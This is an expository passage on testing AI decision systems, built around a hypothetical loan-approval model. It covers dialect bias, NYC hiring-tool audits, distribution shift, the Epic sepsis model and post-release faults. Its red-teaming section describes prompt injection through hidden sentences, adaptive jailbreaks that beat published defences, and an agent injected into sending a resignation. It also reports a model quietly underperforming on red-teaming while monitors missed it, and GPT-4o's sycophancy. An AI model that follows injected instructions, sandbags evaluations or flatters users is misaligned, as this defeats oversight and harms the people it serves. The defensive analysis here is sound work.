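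The contrast is less clear in later studies. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same technique with two collections of text in each dialect. For every model, the five traits most associated with African Americans were unfavourable on average even when the prompt named the group, so these models would have failed the open test as well.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) varied how texts are presented to the model. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a Standard American English version that human annotators had written to express the same intent. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, laziness and politeness. Each model rated every tweet five times, and the researchers used the most common rating.

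The models rated the Standard American English versions of the tweets higher when judging each tweet separately. The difference grew when they were given both versions of a tweet side by side, although other versions of Llama did not show this consistently. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias further, whereas naming race had made models' judgments more positive in earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues. These results don't directly contradict each other, because a dialect label is not a racial label and the studies used different models.

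Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by training the models to give both versions of a tweet the same rating. With Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced bias on intelligence, calmness, politeness, sophistication and articulation. But when tweets appeared side by side, the improvements did not hold consistently across traits. A lender that tested a retrained system on one application at a time could therefore approve it, only for the bias to return when the system ranked competing applications.

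Even when a model's final rating is the same for two dialects, the probabilities it gives to each possible rating can also differ. Kondapally and colleagues compared these probabilities. In the loan system, a similar difference might not affect clear cases but could change the decision in a borderline one.

The training process may help explain this bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites findings that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. It also cites work showing that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on average with texts in the dialect and often gave them lower scores than other texts.

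These experiments used tweets and ratings of intelligence rather than loan applications and credit decisions, so the lender can't use them to estimate how large the effect would be in its own system. To find out, it could have people rewrite applicants' explanations in another dialect without changing the facts, then compare the system's recommendations for the two versions. If officers will use the system to rank applications, the lender should test it on that task too.

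### New York City's mandatory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Employers may use an automated employment decision tool only if it has been audited within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

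For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest group's share. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

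This is a version of the equal-approval measure. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to compare error rates or check whether a score means the same thing in each group. It also sets no pass mark. Tools don't have to meet the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

The ratio can be misleading on its own. If the loan system approved 95% of one group and 80% of another, the impact ratio would be 0.84, above four-fifths, even though the second group would be refused four times as often. Small samples also leave the size of the gap uncertain. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the data fit anything from a small advantage for women to a severe disadvantage. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates,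 equal shares above the median don't show whether each group has an equal chance of an interview.

Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. The law covers only tools that carry enough weight in the decision, so two employers could use identical software and have different duties. Outsiders usually can't tell why an employer published nothing.

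Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier search had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. Both figures can be true because an audit contains many ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 puts it in the 53%.

Most audits also lacked information about who the candidates were. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some candidates, and the auditors left those people out of the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x other people might belong to it, its true selection rate lies between

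s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 women and half the men, so the reported impact ratio for women is 0.9. If another 50 candidates did not state their sex and all were women, the selection rate for women could be from 30% to 63%. The impact ratio could then be as low as 0.6.

By this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which assigns all candidates whose group is unknown to whichever group is being examined. If those candidates resembled the known ones, 28% could have been below 0.8. The law also lets auditors omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so results for Native Hawaiian and American Indian candidates were often absent.

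Some of the data had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and use test data if there are too few real records. One audit used randomly generated scores, which would show roughly equal treatment whatever the tool did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors may also exclude certain periods of historical data if they disclose the exclusion. Despite these weaknesses, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

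Officials did little to catch such problems. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a New York State Comptroller review published in December 2025. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025 and called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. It also had not consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

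DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November advisory to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a data analysis division. The firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Tougher enforcement could bring more audits and more accurate ratios, but an employer could still comply fully without checking whether its tool rejects qualified people in one group more often than in another.

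## Testing for vulnerabilities

Tests for bias compare how a system treats people who apply in good faith. But some applicants will look for an input that makes the system fail, and an average pass rate is weak evidence of whether they will find one.

The loan system described earlier approves any application that has a certain odd sentence hidden in an attached document. If 50 of the year's million applicants use the sentence, the system fails 50 times, or 1 in 20,000. That is well within the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the lender's 3,000 passed tests support. But the system fails every time for those 50 people, and if each borrows $20,000, the lender has paid out $1 million. If someone then posts the sentence online and 5,000 applicants use it, the failure rate rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 200, although the system hasn't changed.

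An attacker studies the system, tries many inputs and keeps whatever works, whereas the 3/n bound assumes that inputs are picked at random. Because outputs vary between runs, the attacker can also submit the same file repeatedly until one attempt succeeds.

### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

Language models have two main vulnerabilities. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to fulfil a request its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer's intentions, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user's.

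Jailbreaks would matter to the lender if applicants could chat with the system, because someone might try to extract another applicant's details. Prompt injection is the greater danger, because the applicant wants the money and also writes the explanation and chooses the documents. An applicant needs no contact with the model's maker to attack this way, unlike someone who uses a planted backdoor.

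Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data. If an applicant types "approve this loan" into the surname field, the program stores those words as the surname. But a language model receives the lender's instructions, the credit policy and the applicant's documents as one long text, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will follow instructions only from the lender.

### Red-teaming as a lower bound

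In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. If a red team gets 12 of 40 forged applications approved, real attackers can do at least as well. If it gets none approved, the lender knows only that this team found nothing with the methods and time it had. Either result is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve. The lender can't calculate an upper bound as it did for ordinary failures, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks.

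Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, likewise conclude that in any experiment testers can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", however hard they try.

Even the lower bound depends on judging correctly whether each attack worked. Developers often use a model as the judge, but Nasr and colleagues warn that an input can fool the judge as well as the system being tested, so they checked their own attacks by hand. A model that carries out the attacks can also make a system look safer than it is by underperforming. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

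### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues showed how much a weak test can underestimate what attackers can do. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead designed attacks for each defence and improved them based on the results.

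| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | 95% or more |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that look for attacks | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

One of the defences that used training had reported a 2% success rate for attackers on a standard benchmark. Adapted attacks on the same kind of task succeeded 96% of the time. Both figures are correct as lower bounds on the success rate attackers could achieve, but it is a mistake to read the 2% as an upper bound.

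The result also depends on how much the attacker knows. Against one defence that relied on a secret, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues also held a public online competition in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on one defence, 178 on another and 69 on a third. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them, often with little feedback from the system. A lender that ran only automated attacks would have missed almost a third of these weaknesses.

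The study gave its attackers generous computing power because it tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. A fraudster who sends forged applications to a real lender gets less feedback, perhaps only an approval or a refusal after several days, and leaves behind a name and a bank account. Filters can also stop careless attackers, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. But if the lender's supplier sells the same model to everyone, the fraudster can practise on another copy first.

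### How long experts need

Testers learn more from a successful attack if they record how much effort it took. The UK's AISI does this when it tests companies' safeguards. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours to break the later model's, and had to develop a new attack.

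That is about 40 times the effort, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work with most of the leading AI companies, Davies also reports that every leading model was jailbroken, although dedicated engineering had made attacks much harder.

Experts can break the model in seven hours, but someone may know a quicker way. If an attack on the loan system took seven hours and an expert charged $200 an hour, it would cost about $1,400. A single fraudulent loan of $20,000 would more than repay that, and the attacker could reuse the method until the lender noticed.

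A good result for one kind of request is also weak evidence that a model's safeguards will hold for others. AISI often found it much easier to break the same model's safeguards on subjects other than biological misuse. Basic, publicly available attacks worked on some recent models. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort that companies put into them.

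Later tests don't suggest that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak will keep rising. Penligent, a security vendor, summarised the safety documentation that OpenAI published for its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. According to that summary, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing up to launch. It developed some of them within hours, although it had extensive inside information that ordinary users lack. In February 2026, AISI had also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program can search for jailbreaks, hours of expert work are no longer a good measure of how difficult an attack is.

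### Resistance to a stated attacker

Developers don't promise to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about an agent that reads web pages and emails and acts on the user's behalf. It compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It adds that the nature of these attacks makes it hard to give guarantees that hold every time.

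The lender therefore can't claim that its system has no vulnerabilities unless it has a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set. It can make a claim about a particular attacker, such as "Two experts with 80 hours, $5,000 and full details of our defences, who may submit 200 trial applications, will not get a forged application approved." A red team with those resources can test this claim, and a customer can judge whether real fraudsters are likely to have more.

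One failed attempt is still weak evidence. Suppose the lender hired 60 such teams, all working independently, and none succeeded. If the teams were a random sample of the attackers in the claim, which is hard to arrange, the lender could apply the 3/n bound to attackers instead of applications and conclude with 95% confidence that at most 3/60, or 5%, of such teams would succeed. Even then, if 200 such teams attacked the system, ten might succeed, and any of the ten could sell the method to others.

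Security certification has long used claims of this form. The evaluation manual of Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, scores each attack on five factors. The total, called the attack potential, measures what an attacker needs to succeed. The table scores two invented attacks on the loan system in this way.

| Factor | Points available | Attack by a skilled amateur | Attack by an expert |
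|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (none) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded secrets) | Public: 0 | Shared under a confidentiality agreement: 3 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (a month or more) | Under a day: 1 | Under a month: 4 |
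| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built kinds) | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | | 5 | 21 |

An attacker with "Basic" potential can carry out an attack that totals up to 9 points. Higher totals require Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) or Beyond High (25 or more) potential. The easiest successful attack determines the level of resistance the maker can claim. If that is the expert's attack, the product resists attackers up to Moderate but fails an evaluation for resistance to High. If the amateur's attack also works, the product fails at every level.

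Certification at the top level still allows known weaknesses if only an attacker with an attack potential beyond High could exploit them. According to the manual, its point values are not mathematically proven, and several weaknesses together may be easier to exploit than their separate scores suggest. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists similar factors in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025).

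For simple mechanisms, evaluators can calculate the effort an attack requires. Common Criteria gives the example of a four-digit code with no repeated digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7, or 5,040, such codes, and the system forbids 14 whose digits run in sequence. An attacker therefore needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours because the terminal allows 60 an hour. Evaluators can't make this calculation for the loan system, because nobody can list all the texts an applicant might write or predict which would work. Its grade would depend on the attacks that evaluators happened to find, and would fall if someone later discovered one that took less effort.

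### Why the claim needs a date

A product's resistance to attack can also fall when attackers get better tools. The UK's AISI measures how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended cyber range. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

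The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safety documentation was less than five months old at the time, had never succeeded.

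In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the network in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9 stresses that the models had advantages: OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests were off, no security staff were defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could break into a real company's network for $50.

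The result does show how quickly estimates of attackers' abilities can go out of date. The institute had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

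Tests on real software and hardware show a similar trend. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in one set of challenges, the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easier challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

Cheaper expertise would lower the lender's grade. Suppose the loan system could claim resistance up to Moderate because of the expert's attack in the table. A year later, anyone can rent a model that does the same work in less than a day. The attacker now needs less than a day (0 points), only proficiency (3), the same confidential information (3), brief access (1) and standard equipment (0). The total falls from 21 to 7, which is Basic, so the system no longer qualifies at any level, even though its code has not changed.

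Anyone who claims that a system resists attack should therefore state the date of the tests and the attackers' tools. The fact that a system resisted two experts for 80 hours means little if the experts lacked the models that fraudsters can now rent. The lender should repeat the tests when much stronger attacking tools appear, even if its own system hasn't changed.

### What testing still achieves

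Red-teaming finds weaknesses that developers can repair, and each repair can force attackers to spend more. This can make red-teaming worth the money even though it can't show that a system is secure and its results soon go out of date.

OpenAI trained a model to search for prompt injections against its Atlas agent and gave the model access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The model found a new class of attack and some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the new attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the new version to all Atlas users. This is evidence that testing can find a weakness before criminals do, but Atlas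 was already on the market, so it doesn't show that testers find everything before release.

Outside testers also find weaknesses. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI says this work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or better filters (*OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety*, 2025).

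Developers can also apply lessons from one model to the next. OpenAI improved the safeguards of GPT-5.6 with jailbreaks found in automated red-teaming, then trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more reliably. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can still use the 8.5% that got through, and adapted attacks could succeed more often. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-6 Astra against new rounds of automated attacks as well as the jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

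Repairs work best if testers attack the system again afterwards. Nasr and colleagues found that training a model on a fixed collection of attacks gave almost no protection against new ones. They report that in image recognition, the training that helped generated new attacks on the model as it learned. The lender should give its red team full details of every repair and ask it to attack again, because a repair that blocks one hidden sentence may not block a reworded version.

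The lender can also limit what a successful attack achieves. OpenAI advises Atlas users to restrict which accounts the agent can access and to check carefully before confirming a purchase or an email. The lender could use a few lines of ordinary code to take the applicant's debts from a credit agency's records instead of the attached documents. The code could also block any loan above the policy's ceiling, even if an applicant's hidden sentence makes the model approve anything.

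## Performance that degrades after release

Better attack tools can overturn a security result without any change to the system. Ordinary performance can also decline while the system stays the same, if the applicants, the economy or the lender's own rules change. Or it can decline because someone replaces the model, edits its instructions or moves it to faulty servers. The lender should distinguish changes to the system from changes around it, because it can retest a changed system before relying on it but can't test in advance how the system will perform on next year's applicants.

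### Three ways the world can change

Distribution shift, a difference between the cases the system was tested on and those it meets in use, has three basic forms.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose the system errs on 1% of salaried applicants and 5% of self-employed ones. If the self-employed grow from 10% of applicants to 30%, the overall error rate rises from 1.4% to 2.2%, even though the error rate for each group hasn't changed.

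In label shift, an outcome becomes more or less frequent, but the people with that outcome look the same as before. Suppose half of borrowers who go on to default have a recent overdraft, compared with a tenth of those who repay. If 4% of all borrowers default, about 17% of those with an overdraft will default. If a recession doubles the overall default rate to 8%, that 17% rises to about 30%. A risk score fitted to the earlier years would then greatly underestimate the risk for people with overdrafts.

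Concept drift occurs when the correct answer for the same input changes. If the lender lowers its debt ceiling from 40% to 35% of income, it should refuse an applicant at 38% whom it would have approved a month earlier. Economic changes can have a similar effect, for instance when an industry that used to offer secure jobs begins to shrink.

Real changes often mix these forms, and it can be hard to tell whether a system is handling them or failing. Upstart (2025), an American company that uses AI to assess loan applications, told shareholders that its risk models had responded to economic signals by approving fewer people and raising interest rates. Its conversion rate, roughly the share of enquiries that end in a loan, fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in one quarter. In American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*, the technology chief replied that the company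 designed the model to respond quickly to such changes. Repayment records would be the best evidence on whether it overreacted, but they take months or years to build up.

### A bound on error in use

Like the 3/n bound, the standard bounds in machine learning don't hold when live cases come from a different mix than the tests, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes. A bound that does allow for a difference comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers models that choose between two answers, such as approval and refusal:

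error in use ≤ error in testing + ½d + λ

Both added terms depend on the full set of models that a particular method could produce. The term ½d is the largest difference, across all pairs of these models, between how often the two disagree on test files and how often they disagree on live files. The term λ is the smallest total that any one of these models gets when its error rates on test files and live files are added together. If the system errs on 1% of test files, ½d is 6% and λ is 2%, then it errs on at most 9% of live files.

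The proof compares the system with the model that achieves λ, which we can call the joint model:

1. If the system gets a live file wrong, either the joint model also gets it wrong or the two models disagree. The system's error in use is therefore at most the joint model's error in use plus their rate of disagreement on live files.
2. By the definition of d, that rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher than on test files.
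3. On a test file, the two models can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree there no more often than their two test error rates combined.

Adding these up gives the system's test error, ½d, and the joint model's two error rates, which together make λ.

The lender can't calculate this bound before release because estimating d requires applications from live use, though not the right answers to them. Ben-David and colleagues estimate d by training a program to tell the two sets of files apart. If the best program of a suitable kind still mislabels 40% of the files in each set, the estimate of ½d is 1 − (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.2. Even this slight ability to tell the files apart would add 20 percentage points to the bound.

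Calculating the λ term also requires the right answers for live files. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls the term "nonestimable", and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) says it is usually intractable to compute and often makes the bound very loose.

The change in the debt ceiling shows why λ matters. Suppose 5% of files, both before and after the change, have debts between 35% and 40% of income. A model that isn't told the date must be wrong about each of these files under one of the two policies, so λ is at least 5%. But the old and new files look the same, so d is zero, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

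Estimating d from a limited sample adds another term, which grows with the flexibility of the class of models, and a standard measure of that flexibility is the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the lender has 100,000 files of each kind, the extra term is about 2, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Language models are far more flexible, so the lender won't get a usable figure from the bound. The lender can still use the bound's terms to decide what to measure after release.

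### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

In 2018, the hospital-records software company Epic Systems released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't.

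*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system and found that the model had an AUC of only 0.63. At the alert level studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

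Epic's tests had missed this largely because of how they determined who had sepsis and when it began. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by recognising cases that staff already suspected. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and removed scores from after staff had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study.

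This case therefore doesn't show that the model got worse over time, because it may have been just as weak on its first day in Michigan. Epic's figures didn't reveal the weakness, and outside researchers found it only by comparing the model's scores with patients' records. Later work supported their finding. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a combined AUC of 0.65 from three studies. Results from individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the bottom of Epic's range.

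Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Epic's internal tests at three sites gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, so the developer's tests were a much better guide to performance than they had been for the first version.

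To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its alert threshold from elsewhere could therefore miss many more patients or face many more false alarms. Measured performance also depends on how predictions are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Staff have to respond to predictions as they arrive, so the higher figure can make the warnings look better than they are.

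### Ageing on apparently stable data

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how a model's performance changes with time since training. They tested four common types of model, from a simple linear one to a small neural network, on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They chose datasets in which the quantity to be predicted did not change abruptly, and kept only the pairings of model and dataset that predicted well at first.

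For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 releases. Each time, they picked a random release date, trained the model on the preceding year of data, and tested it on data from a later date. They measured error as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, and divided the error on the later data by the error at release. A result of 2 means that the error had doubled.

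Performance declined over time in 91% of the combinations. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a year or more and then broke down quickly, with nothing in the data to explain the timing. On one dataset, a neural network broke down this way while a linear model stayed accurate for years. In other cases the typical error barely changed but the worst errors grew, which an average would have hidden. All these models had passed a test at release, and the decline showed up only in later data.

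The 91% includes slight declines as well as severe ones, so it isn't the chance that a model becomes useless. The experiment also didn't include language models, and its models predicted quantities instead of reading documents. Still, the experiment shows that apparently stable conditions are weak evidence that a model will stay accurate. Research on checking models in use has been slow to catch up. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) found that medical models had still received little attention after release compared with before.

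### When the supplier changes the system

The lender's supplier can alter the system overnight, sometimes to improve it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests.

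The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

The A/B test was a poor way to detect this fault, because people often like being agreed with. A lender would make a similar mistake if it judged its loan system by asking applicants whether they were satisfied. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

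OpenAI noticed the fault from early use and users' feedback. By Sunday, two days after completing the release, it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

Performance can also fall when the model hasn't changed at all. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the computers and software that ran its Claude models:

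- From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes made very unlikely pieces of text probable. Thai characters could appear in an English answer, for example.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips. The system sometimes discarded the most probable next piece of text. A workaround from the previous December had been hiding this fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

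Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults were also intermittent, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose a routing error affects 0.8% of the lender's applications and causes a wrong recommendation in a tenth of those. That is one application in 1,250, so the lender would need about 3,750 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

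Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and corrected most of the faults in early September. In response, it developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

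Users were also the first to notice the next major decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in products built around Claude, including the programming tool Claude Code.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Result of the checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
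| A fault that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff found nothing |
| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

Anthropic knew that the first change reduced quality but misjudged how much users would mind. The deletion fault affected only sessions resumed after being left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. After users complained, Anthropic tested the new instruction on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a vague general decline. By then, some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and an executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering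 tasks", according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic now plans to put changes that might reduce quality through a trial period and a broader set of tests, then release them more gradually. The lender can protect itself further by requiring its supplier to announce changes and keep the old version available while the lender reruns its own tests. That wouldn't catch a fault like those of 2025, when the supplier didn't know anything had changed.

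### Monitoring and why its warnings come late

The lender therefore needs to keep measuring after release. Every week, it can track the applications (such as the share from self-employed people), the system's outputs (such as the approval rate), and the errors that loan officers find in a random sample. Complaints and overturned decisions are useful too, but people complain more about some mistakes than others, and they are unlikely to complain about a loan that the system should have refused.

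Applications and outputs are available immediately, so the lender can compare each week's figures with those from the test period, or train a program to tell old files from new ones, as in the estimate of d. A large difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the system is making more errors. Vela and colleagues found that some models stayed accurate while the data drifted and others failed without obvious drift. They conclude that drift alone is a poor signal for retraining.

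Errors are better evidence. A control chart, a method from manufacturing, sets a limit on how much a measurement may vary before someone investigates. Suppose officers check 1,000 random recommendations a week and normally find 2% wrong, or 20. The standard deviation of the weekly count is

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, so 34 errors or more would raise an alarm. Chance alone would cause an alarm only about once in eight years. But if the error rate rose to 3%, the officers would find 30 errors in an average week, and the chance of an alarm each week would be only about one in four. The lender would wait about four weeks on average for an alarm, while the system made almost 200 extra errors a week.

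The lender might instead compare two periods, such as this quarter and the last. By the formula used earlier to compare approval rates, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes roughly this many checked cases in each period:

n = 16 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 0.01² = 3,900

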